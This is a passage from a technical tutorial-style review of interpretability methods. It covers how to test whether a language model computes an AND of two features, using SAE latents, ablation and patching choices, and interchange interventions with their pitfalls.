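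They then tested how often this matters, using one SAE for each of four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They ranked latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the probability of the right answer, then ablated them. For "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised this to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. The selection rule for this example required such a contrast, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

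The aggregate results are better evidence. For each ablation, Guo and colleagues compared the actual effect with two predictions, one from a probe and one from the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in each activation. The gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe was at a slight disadvantage because it read only the last token, where many of the latents never fired. For those latents it predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. But a researcher who ranks latents by their activity on the last token would miss the same latents.

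The gradient needs only one backward pass per prompt, so it is a quick way to shortlist parts. It cannot replace the four runs, because the gradient predictions for two latents add up and therefore always give a contrast of zero. The shortlist should come from prompts on which both parts are present. On a prompt with neither, each part of a perfect AND has no effect alone, so the shortlist would omit both.

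For the same reason, each part needs its own readout. If adding "French" does not raise *pourvoi*, the model may also require "legal", or the direction may not represent French. To tell these apart, the researcher can check whether adding the direction raises ordinary French words over their English translations.

### Latents that fail to read or fail to write

A latent's decoder direction can match a feature almost perfectly and still be useless for ablation. Bal (2026) showed this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a small artificial model whose true features were known. The model compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on these eight-dimensional representations, including a good one that allowed four latents to fire at a time and a deliberately degraded one that allowed 13. He matched each of the 22 features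 to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign. He then presented each feature alone 500 times, recorded whether its latent fired, and ablated the latent. In a separate steering test, he left the feature out and forced the latent on.

In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired for their feature, compared with two of 22 (9%) in the good SAE. Bal calls such latents causally inert. The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed a standard bar for recovery (a cosine similarity of 0.90), but according to the body of the paper, only one of the 17 passed it. A rerun with fixed random seeds gives a fairer comparison. In the degraded SAE, 18 features passed the bar, and three of their latents (17%) were inert. The good SAE again had two inert latents out of 22.

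The two failures in the good SAE were among its closest matches, with similarities above 0.999. The model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. For example, latent 78 pointed along feature 1 and directly away from feature 8. A latent cannot have a negative activation, so latent 78 fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. Ablating it did not affect feature 8. But when Bal pushed the model's activation in the direction opposite to the latent's, feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other features moved on average.

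Bal distinguishes failing to read, where the latent does not fire when the feature is present, from failing to write, where pushing along the latent's direction does not move the feature. All five opposite pairs in the two SAEs failed to read but could write. In an AND test, such a part would seem to have no effect when ablated and a large effect when added, which a researcher could easily mistake for an interaction with the starting point. Checking whether the latent fires on text that contains the part takes almost no effort and catches the problem.

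These rates come from one small model and one training run, so they can't tell us what to expect in a language model. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using a difference-of-means direction for each concept from eight prompts that had it and eight that lacked it. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. If "French" and "legal" both matched the same latent, an experimenter could not use it to switch them on and off separately.

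### What "off" means

Let x be the model's activation at one token, f how strongly the latent for part A fires there, and d that latent's unit-length decoder direction. An asterisk marks a value taken from another text.

| Edit | New activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x - f d | Off: the SAE finds none of the part |
| Mean ablation | x + (m - f) d | Off: the part has its average strength m |
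| Resample ablation | x + (f\* - f) d | Off: the part is as strong as in a text that lacks it |
| Addition | x + s d | On: the part is stronger by s than before |
| Patching a direction v | x + (v·x\* - v·x) v | On or off: x lies as far along v as the other text does |
| Patching a subspace | x + PPᵀ(x\* - x) | The same for several directions, the columns of P |

Zero ablation suits SAE latents because they are usually zero. It is less suited to a direction found with a probe or a difference of means. Suppose activations lie 20 units along the "French" direction on English text and 26 units on French text. Setting the French value to zero moves the activation 20 units past the English value instead of to it, and the model may never operate there.

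Mean ablation avoids that, but the average has to be taken only over texts without the part. If a latent fires at 10 on French and 0 elsewhere, and half the texts are French, averaging over all of them gives 5, which leaves the latent half on. Resample ablation takes the value from one text without the part at a time, so the value is always one that the model has actually produced, though it varies somewhat between draws. The other text should match the original in everything except the part. To switch off "French" in a French contract, the natural choice is an English contract.

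When adding a part, researchers can reasonably raise its latent to its typical value on text where it fires. If that value is 10 and the latent is already at 3, they should add 7. Some published experiments have used much greater strengths, multiplying a feature by as much as 15. Guo and colleagues found that effects stop being proportional to the amount added at such strengths. When they added one times a latent's maximum activation, the effect differed from the gradient prediction by more than half of that prediction for 4% to 24% of the latents they had ranked by association, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. If doubling one part no longer doubles its effect, the effects of two parts may not add up either, even if the model doesn't use their combination.

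All the SAE edits in the table change x directly instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, so they keep the reconstruction error e, the part of x that the SAE fails to capture. If a researcher left x alone in the run with both parts on but used edited reconstructions in the other three, those three runs would also lack e, and the contrast would include the effect of losing it. Dropping e from all four runs would be more consistent, but the experiment would then test a slightly damaged model. Keeping e, however, means that a part may not be switched off completely. If the SAE captures only four fifths of the French direction, for example, the remaining fifth stays in e.

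The edit must also reach every token where the part is available. In a French text, "French" is available at nearly every token, so if the researcher removes it only at the last one, attention can bring it back from the others. Guo and colleagues ablated latents at every token but the first. The edit must also come before the model combines the parts. If an earlier layer has already computed "French AND legal", removing "French" afterwards doesn't change that result.

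### When the two directions overlap

The directions for French (A) and legal (B) may not be perpendicular, which can make the two parts appear to interact when they don't. Suppose A points along (1, 0) and B along (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. A text has both parts at strength 5, so its activation is 5 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). The model measures how far the activation lies along each direction and adds the two numbers, so it contains no AND. Along A this is 8, and along B it is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8, for a readout of 16.

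If the researcher switches A off by removing everything along its direction, the activation becomes (0, 4), whose component along B is 3.2. A text with only B would have the activation (3, 4), whose component along B is 5. So removing A this way also removes 36% of B. Subtracting A at its own strength, 5 × (1, 0), instead gives exactly (3, 4).

| Setting | Removing everything along the direction | Readout | Subtracting the part's strength | Readout |
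|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | (8, 4) | 16 | (8, 4) | 16 |
| A off | (0, 4) | 3.2 | (3, 4) | 8 |
| B off | (3.2, -2.4) | 3.2 | (5, 0) | 8 |
| Both off | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Contrast | | 9.6 | | 0 |

With the cruder edit, a plain sum has an interaction share of 9.6 / 16 = 0.6 because the joint edit is not the sum of the single edits. Switching off A changes the activation by (-8, 0) and switching off B changes it by (-4.8, -6.4), but switching off both changes it by (-8, -4) rather than (-12.8, -6.4). When the joint edit is exactly the sum of the single edits, any readout that is linear in the activation has a contrast of zero, however much the directions overlap. Researchers can check whether the joint edit equals this sum before they run the model.

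Subtraction works here because the strengths were known. An SAE only estimates them, and when the directions overlap, it can include some of A's strength in its estimate for B. The contrast of a linear readout would still be zero, but the separate effects of A and B would be wrong. Running the edited activation through the SAE's encoder again and comparing B's strength with its usual value on text that has B without A helps detect this error.

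### Editing the prompt instead

A researcher can also change the text instead of the activations. For the French legal latent, this takes four prompts: a French contract, an English contract, a French recipe and an English recipe. To study how a model finishes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from the same sentence in Italian to find where the model stores the language, and from "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark. An Italian sentence about the Louvre would add the fourth combination.

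Every activation in a four-prompt design is natural, because the model computed it from real text. But the prompts differ in more than the intended parts. Translating a contract changes its length and tokens, and turning it into a recipe changes nearly all of its content. A contrast between the four prompts shows that the model's behaviour depends on the combination, but not that it depends on the directions the researcher has labelled "French" and "legal". Editing activations tests those directions, but is more likely to produce unnatural activations. If both designs give a large contrast, the evidence for an AND is much stronger than from either alone.

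The way a prompt is changed also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared swapping key words for similar ones with adding random noise to the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the apparent peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. In GPT-2 Small, on a task about which of two people receives an object, noise made one attention head seem to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. The head normally detects that a name has occurred twice, and the noise had largely stopped it from doing so. This is a good reason for a two-by-two design to replace "French" with another language rather than add noise to its embedding.

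### Activations the model never produces

Even a careful edit can push activations outside the range that occurs on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose all natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1, with one text's activation at (1, 0) and another's at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The team found similar divergence in real models for difference-of-means edits, SAE reconstructions and patches along learned directions.

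Some of this is harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which an edited activation is unusual, they compute the same thing as before. The trouble starts when the edit wakes up a unit that real text never activates. Grant and colleagues built a small network that separates class A from class B with three units, each of which passes on only positive values. The third unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ - h₃ - h₄)

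and is silent on all natural inputs. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5), to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5). The network now answers "class A", apparently confirming that the direction carries the class. But the first two units, which normally recognise class A, are both silent, and the answer comes entirely from the third.

A unit like this is especially risky when testing for an AND, because it adds up several inputs and fires only above a threshold. Pushing two parts together may activate it when pushing either one alone would not. The four outcomes would then look like a conjunction that the model never computes on real text. A researcher can check for this by listing the units that become active in the edited runs and seeing whether they are ever active on natural text with the same parts.

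One of the four settings may also be impossible in real text because one part implies the other. For example, "the word *short*" never occurs without "starts with S", so we can't observe how the model responds to the first part alone. A researcher can still create that activation artificially, but the result is less trustworthy than those from the other three settings.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

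Patching a direction carries a further risk when the researcher found the direction by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching such a direction can change the output as intended even if the model does not use that direction.

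Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, from an input of 3 into an input of 1, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant one.

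The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model normally prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in one of the model's MLP layers, the layers of neurons between its attention layers. Patching this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching all the neurons in the layer raised it by 8%. After the team removed the portion of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, patching cut the preference by only 13.5%.

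They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Removing the disconnected portion of this direction reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so most of the effect did not depend on that portion. This check is quick and worth running on any direction found by training.

Researchers disagree about whether the MLP result is an illusion, and Wu and colleagues have disputed the dormant-pathway explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general account that does not depend on settling this. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular pieces, the effects of patching each piece add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. So if one piece has three times the effect of the whole, the remaining pieces must together have about twice the effect of the whole in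 the opposite direction. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will select such a piece. On a film-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS found a direction just before the output with three times the effect of the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared.

They recommend patching the whole activation as a reference because it requires no training. In an AND test, the researcher does this by copying the whole activation from a French legal text into a text that is neither French nor legal. If patching only the French and legal directions moves *pourvoi* further than patching the whole activation, the excess comes from the choice of directions and can inflate the contrast.

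## Whether the latent itself responds as an AND

We can switch the parts on and off and measure the composite latent's own activation in each run, but this alone can't show that the model computes an AND. The activation comes from the SAE's encoder, which is not part of the model and can turn a plain sum into an AND. The French legal latent could therefore seem to respond as an AND, firing only in the run with both parts, even if the model only adds them.

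### How an encoder turns a sum into an AND

Let a ("French") and b ("legal") be perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose the model's activation x is a + b on French legal text, a on other French text, b on other legal text, and zero on everything else. The model then only adds the two features. Suppose also that an SAE latent has encoder direction w = a + b and a bias of -1.5.

| Value | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast | Share |
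|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | -1.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The latent is a perfect AND entirely because of its bias. With a bias of -0.5, its share would be one third, and with no bias it would just sum its inputs.

A neuron can use the same arithmetic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan - 1) as the simplest way for a neuron to detect the name Michael Jordan. But a neuron's threshold is part of the model and later layers receive the neuron's output, while nothing in the model receives an SAE latent's activation.

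If a researcher edits x at the latent's own site and reads the latent there, the experiment tests only the encoder, because the model does no computation between the edit and the readout. If the researcher instead reads the logit of *pourvoi* after the same edit, the experiment tests how the model's later layers respond.

To learn about the model from the latent, the researcher has to edit an earlier layer and read the latent's value before the ReLU. Suppose the edits are at layer 5 and the SAE is at layer 10. If the layers between them only pass the two parts along, the four values are those in the table's first row, and the contrast is zero. If those layers also add a third direction whenever both parts are present, and the encoder gives it a weight of 1, the last value rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the contrast rises from 0 to 1. A zero contrast could also mean that the model had combined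 the parts before layer 5, so the test is worth repeating with edits at earlier layers.

Some SAEs have an AND built in. In KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, each latent has two parents, u and v. Both are weighted sums of the numbers in x, and the latent's activation is

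√(uv) if u and v are both positive, and 0 otherwise

If u reads a and v reads b, the four outcomes for the sum above are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The design gives clearer latents and tends to show less absorption, but the formula guarantees a share of 1. The useful readouts are u and v themselves, which have no threshold.

The parents are also ready-made candidates for A and B, but a parent can respond to several things, and the parents' labels can be a poor guide to the latent even when the AND is built in. In one example, a parent responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas, and three of its four partners each picked out one of those meanings. With the fourth, which responded to distinctive names and abbreviations, it produced a latent for steroids and hormones, which neither parent's description mentions.

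### Latents that drop out when a part is added

The encoder's threshold also complicates studies that count which latents fire. Bolik and colleagues, who found that many latents for "shovel" stop firing in "yellow shovel", also checked how far below the threshold these latents were. Among the lost latents that had been active earlier in the network, about 80% had values near zero on the noun itself and few were strongly negative, so the adjective rarely suppressed them strongly. A latent that barely fires on "shovel" can stop firing after a small change that involves no interaction.

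Their toy models give some idea of how often this happens when each activation is just a sum of known features. The latents for two features together mostly matched the latents for each feature alone, with overlap scores typically between 0.8 and 1, though narrow SAEs lost some latents. The losses in language models were larger, which may point to a real interaction. One could test this by measuring each latent's value before the threshold on "thing", "yellow thing", "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and checking whether adding "yellow" changes the value by the same amount for both nouns.

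The problem is worse in SAEs that allow only a fixed number of latents to fire. When a new latent starts firing, another has to stop, even if its pre-activation has not changed.

### Contrasts of whole activation vectors

A latent's value before the ReLU measures the activation along only one direction. The interaction contrast also works on the whole vector:

C = x11 - x10 - x01 + x00

Here x11 is the activation with both parts, x10 with only the first, x01 with only the second, and x00 with neither. If the rest of the text contributes m and the parts add a and b, these four vectors are m + a + b, m + a, m + b and m, and C is zero. If the model also writes a direction p with strength c when both parts are present, C = cp. For a latent with encoder direction w, the contrast of its value before the ReLU is w·C, because the bias cancels. This contrast can be zero even when the model writes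 a pair direction, because w may be perpendicular to p.

C need not be a new direction. For example, a model might weaken "French" once it has written "French legal", which would give C = p - 0.5a. Noise also means that the length of C is almost never zero. Averaging C over many prompts before measuring its length helps, because only a direction that recurs across prompts remains after averaging.

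The same idea extends to variables with many values. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) takes a model's last-token activations over all combinations of three variables and splits each activation into an overall mean, a term for each variable, a term for each pair and a term for all three. For two variables with two values each, the pair term for "both" is C/4. The paper then studies the structure of the interaction terms and their causal role at different network depths.

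### Why normalisation produces a contrast

Most language models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer reads it. This normalisation makes C nonzero even for a sum. Let m, a and b be perpendicular, each with length one, and rescale every activation to length one as well:

| Run | Along m | Along a | Along b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
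| B only | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.16 | -0.13 | -0.13 |

C is 27% as long as the change from "neither" to "both", even though the model only added the two features. Their total length is fixed, so adding "legal" weakens "French".

However, rescaling a vector cannot give it a new direction. If the parts simply add, x11 stays within the span of x00, x10 and x01 (the set of all their weighted sums), whatever the rescaling. A researcher can therefore remove from C everything in that span, and rescaling cannot explain what is left. But this also removes any real interaction that strengthens or weakens the parts themselves.

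A useful second check is to run the same test on a pair of features with no plausible conjunction, keeping the base text, strengths and overlap between directions the same. For French and legal, the comparison pair might be French and "in capital letters". If normalisation is the whole explanation, both pairs should give contrasts of about the same length. Pairs of random directions with matched lengths and overlaps control for rescaling more exactly, but they produce unnatural activations, so it is best to use both kinds of comparison pair.

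### Athletes' names

Athletes' names are a good test case because a first name and a surname jointly determine the sport. A model has to connect Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without concluding that every Michael or every Duncan plays it. Google DeepMind's team reduced this kind of recall to five consecutive MLP layers in a pretrained model, which could tell football, baseball and basketball players apart with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. The input to these layers was, by construction, the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, so its contrast was zero and any later contrast had to arise within the five layers.

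The team compared Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If each full name's vector is just the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector, both pairs have the same midpoint. The distance between the two midpoints is half the length of C. The team divided this distance by the same distance for arbitrary unknown names, so 0 means a perfect sum and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than any others.

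Most MLP outputs scored between 0.6 and 0.7. The score for the residual stream, which still carries the original sum, rose from about 0.3 after the first of the five layers to 0.5 after the last. With shuffled weights, the MLPs scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training had made them break up the sum more than an arbitrary non-linear layer would.

But the scores were about the same when the original names were also unknown to the model. The layers seem to give pairs of names their own directions whether or not there is a fact to recall. So a large vector contrast, even one that exceeds a random baseline, does not show that the model uses the conjunction. The team suggests that the latent for "the" in mathematical text could arise in the same way, as an intersection that an MLP layer represents but no later computation uses.

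To find where the AND arises, the team measured the interaction contrast of individual neurons, which it calls the non-linear excess, before and after each neuron's activation function (a smooth relative of the ReLU). The contrast is larger after the function if the neuron computes an AND, but is already present in the input if the neuron only passes on an earlier one. For each athlete, the outcome with both parts came from one name, the outcomes with one part from about 100 names each, and the outcome with neither from about 10,000.

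The team then weighted each neuron's increase by its direct effect on an attention head that reads out the sport. The increases accounted for a median of only 23% of the total contrast reaching that head, so much of the combining had probably already happened in earlier layers. The team called this strong evidence but was cautious about relying on it, because the calculation takes a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices. The results held up under other choices.

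A latent for "Michael Jordan" may therefore have no single AND gate behind it. When the team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan, the effects on one fact were almost uncorrelated with the effects on another. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a form of recall in which learned embeddings encode the relations directly and the MLP does not act as a memory for pairs of embeddings, which is even further from having one gate per pair.

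The swapped names also give a rare case where observing when a latent fires is informative. Suppose a latent's value before the threshold exceeds t for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, so the two values total more than 2t. If the activations are sums, the values for the swapped names have the same total, so at least one of them must also exceed t. If a latent with a linear encoder and a fixed threshold fires on both athletes but on neither swapped name, it must therefore be responding to something other than a sum. We can't draw this conclusion about a latent that fires on only one combination, such as the French legal latent.

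### Splitting the latent's decoder direction

To find out whether the model uses a pair direction, a researcher can split the latent's decoder direction d into a part inside the span of A and B and a remainder r:

d = (d·a)a + (d·b)b + r

This formula assumes that a and b are perpendicular and have length one. If they overlap, the inside part is the weighted sum of a and b that comes closest to d. Suppose d = 0.6a + 0.6b + 0.53p, where p is a pair direction, and the latent fires at 5. Ablating the inside part subtracts 3 units of French and 3 of legal from the activation. Ablating the remainder subtracts about 2.6 units of p and leaves French and legal unchanged. The researcher runs each ablation separately on French legal text and measures the change in *pourvoi*.

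| Removing the inside part | Removing the remainder | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | No effect | The model uses the latent's direction as a sum of A and B |
| No effect | Large effect | The model uses something beyond A and B, possibly a pair direction |
| Large effect | Large effect | The SAE has folded A and B into a latent for a pair direction or another feature |
| No effect | No effect | The latent is an unused by-product, the readout is a poor choice, or a backup compensates |

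In the first case, a later layer might still combine the parts with its own threshold. The split only shows that this latent's direction contributes nothing extra.

Even if the remainder has an effect, it might be an ordinary third feature, such as formality. The four runs help distinguish such a feature from a pair direction. The activation along a pair direction should change only in the run with both parts, whereas formality should already rise with "legal" alone. Adding r to a text with neither part is another good test, because a pair direction that later layers use should raise *pourvoi* even there.

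The remainder can also contain leftovers of A and B. Suppose the latent is a pure merged sum, with d halfway between the true French and legal directions, but the researcher's estimate of "French" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction. If the estimation error is perpendicular to "legal", removing the estimated parts leaves a remainder 31% as long as d that comes entirely from "French". Ablating this remainder could lower *pourvoi*, which could be mistaken for evidence of a conjunction.

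Google DeepMind's team ran into a similar problem with a neuron that responds to baseball players. The team removed from each athlete's activation everything in the span of about 1,500 other athletes' activations. The neuron still scored a random baseball player above a random athlete from another sport about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This looked like evidence that the neuron used information specific to each athlete, but the team later realised that the other activations were noisy, so removing their span might not completely remove a shared "baseball" direction.

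### A decoder with terms for pairs

An ordinary SAE can represent a pair direction only by giving it a latent of its own. PolySAE, which Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, introduced, adds terms for pairs to the decoder. For two latents, leaving out some higher-order terms, the reconstruction is

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₁f₂p₁₂

where b is now the decoder's offset. The product f₁f₂ is zero unless both latents fire, so the last term is the vector contrast of the reconstruction. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn separately. In GPT-2 Small, PolySAE therefore builds every pair direction out of 64 shared ones. One strong pair joined a latent for "star" with a latent for "coffee" and was active on "Starbucks".

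Koromilas and colleagues argue that these terms capture composition and not mere co-occurrence. Across pairs of latents, the strength of the pair term had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two fired together. An ordinary SAE has no pair terms, so they used the covariance of its latents' activations for comparison, which had a correlation of 0.82. This comparison is lopsided because covariance is almost a measure of co-occurrence by definition, and random pair terms would also have a correlation near zero. The result shows that PolySAE's pair terms don't simply record how often latents fire together, but showing that the pairs are meaningful takes other evidence. Koromilas and colleagues provide some evidence by using a language model as a judge, which gave 8,550 of 70,000 pairs (12%) a score above 0.9 for matching the combined concept.

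The pair terms did not make reconstruction more accurate overall. Across twelve combinations of model and SAE type, the error was higher with PolySAE in seven, lower in three and the same in two. Better reconstruction would have been the most direct sign that the activations contain pair directions, but its absence does not rule them out, because an ordinary SAE can use separate latents for common combinations and one of PolySAE's constraints slightly raised its error.

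The steering test used 27 combined concepts, with twelve prompts for each. Adding the two PolySAE directions for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2 Small made it complete a prompt about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". The target word moved up the model's ranking on 230 of the 324 prompts and down on three. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts.

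The abstract describes this as steering with the learned interaction directions, but the experiment added only d₁ + d₂ and left out p₁₂. It also didn't test each direction alone, so "oil" alone might have been enough for some prompts. The results suggest that PolySAE learns better single directions, but they provide little evidence about its pair terms. Testing the pair terms would take five runs: neither direction, each alone, both, and both with the pair term.

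### Pairs that the model stores as a sum

A model can also depend on a pair of features without writing a direction for the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warned in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that some ways of combining features could hide important information from methods that look for meaningful directions. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a small example, a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Its prompts list facts such as "Alice lives in Paris", then ask for the attribute that goes with a given entity and relation.

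The model's first layer writes an "address" for each fact, which identifies its entity and relation. According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project member's account of the work, the average address for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs was almost exactly

overall mean + entity vector + relation vector

This sum explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, so the vector contrast was close to zero. A linear probe could still identify the exact pair every time, but that isn't evidence of a pair direction. The probe can score every pair by adding its evidence for the entity to its evidence for the relation, and the correct pair has the highest total.

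The SAEs did much worse than the probe. In the residual stream after the first layer, the best latent for each pair had an average F1 score of 0.195, where 1 means that a latent fires on all the right cases and no others. The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance there but had not learned latents for the pairs that the model used.

Sums can encode order as well. *Order by Scale* finds that the relative strengths of two vectors in a different small transformer indicate which item came first. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trains SAEs on this model and finds latents whose values correspond to different orders. Recording only whether such a latent fires would miss part of what it represents.

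In the address model, the conjunction appears in the second layer, where attention compares the question with each address. Suppose a matching entity and a matching relation each add 10 to the attention score. A fact that matches on both scores 20, and one that matches on only one scores 10. Attention exponentiates the scores before comparing them, so a full match gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight as a half match. The model therefore retrieves almost nothing from a half match, even though the scores are sums. In the real model, the correct fact had the highest score on every test prompt.

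Patching confirmed that the model uses the addresses. Copying the correct fact's address onto another fact left neither fact's answer clearly favoured. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's answer, and the average logit difference went from 24.46 in favour of the original answer to 24.49 in favour of the other. These patches moved the entity and the relation together, so they do not show how the model would respond if only one changed.

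## Interchange tests of "A and B" against rival causal models

Patching can also test a complete hypothesis about how two parts combine. The researcher writes down a small causal model, matches each of its variables to a place in the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect in the model and the network. This approach is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives its general theory, but testing for an AND needs only a small part of it.

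### Swaps with one and two sources

For French legal text, the small model has three variables. A is 1 if the text is French, B is 1 if it is legal, and C is A AND B. The output depends only on C, and is "yes" if the network favours *pourvoi* and "no" otherwise. The researcher might map A and B to two directions at layer 5, and C to the composite latent's direction at layer 10.

An interchange intervention needs a base text, which the network processes, and a source text, which supplies a value. Suppose the base is an English contract and the source is a French recipe. In the small model, copying A from the source changes the base's A from 0 to 1. B is already 1, so C becomes 1 and the answer changes from no to yes. In the network, the researcher copies the activation along the "French" direction from the recipe's run into the contract's run, then computes the later layers. If the network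 now favours *pourvoi*, its result matches the small model's. The small model is an abstraction of the network if the results match for all such swaps.

A swap can also take A from one source and B from another. Suppose the base is an English recipe, A comes from a French recipe, and B comes from an English contract. The small model again predicts "yes". Neither source is French legal text, so the swap can't copy a conjunction that was already present in a source. If a single French contract supplied both values, the two copied directions might also carry some of "French legal".

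Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of tested swaps on which the network's output matches the small model's:

IIA = matching swaps / all swaps tested

### Which swaps tell the rivals apart

The three rivals to the AND model use only A, only B, or the plain sum of A and B. The table gives each model's prediction, from 0 (no effect on *pourvoi*) to 1 (the full effect).

| Base text | Swap | A, B afterwards | AND | A only | B only | Sum | Discriminates? |
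|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recipe | A from a French recipe | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | Yes |
| English recipe | B from an English contract | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | Yes |
| English recipe | A from a French recipe, B from an English contract | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| English contract | A from a French recipe | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| French recipe | B from an English contract | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
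| French contract | A from an English recipe | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | Yes |
| French contract | B from a French recipe | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | Yes |
| French contract | A from an English contract, B from a French recipe | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

As in the four-run test, only cases with exactly one part on can distinguish an AND from its rivals. The researcher needs both kinds of case, because an AND and "B only" make the same prediction when only A is on, as do an AND and "A only" when only B is on.

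The two single swaps into a French contract are the most informative rows in the table, because a direction with no effect at all would fail them. It would pass the single swaps into an English recipe, where the AND model predicts no change.

IIA alone can't distinguish an AND from a sum, because it compares only the final answers, and a sum differs from an AND in giving an intermediate readout when one part is present. In the earlier additive model, the readout is 1.2 or 1.3 with one part and 2.4 with both. If any readout above 1.5 counts as a yes, this model matches an AND on every swap, and if the cutoff is 1, it matches an OR. So the researcher should record the readout as well as the answer.

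### How a score of 75% can mean nothing

Suppose A and B are independent and each is present in half the texts. If the researcher copies A between randomly chosen texts, all four combinations are equally common after the swap, and the AND is false in three of them. A network that always answers no therefore has an IIA of 75%. So does a network that uses only A, because it is wrong only when A is present and B is absent. Even a swap that has no effect scores 75%, because the right answer stays the same three quarters of the time.

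| What the network does | Neither | A on | B on | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes A AND B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers no | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Uses only A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Uses only B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Ignores the swap of A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Computes A OR B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

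Rarer parts make the problem worse. If each part is present in 10% of texts, a model that always answers no scores 99%. Giving the yes and no cases equal weight lowers "always no" to 50% in the table's setting but raises "only A" to 83%, so it doesn't solve the problem. Researchers should report the accuracy for each of the four states, which distinguishes all six rows.

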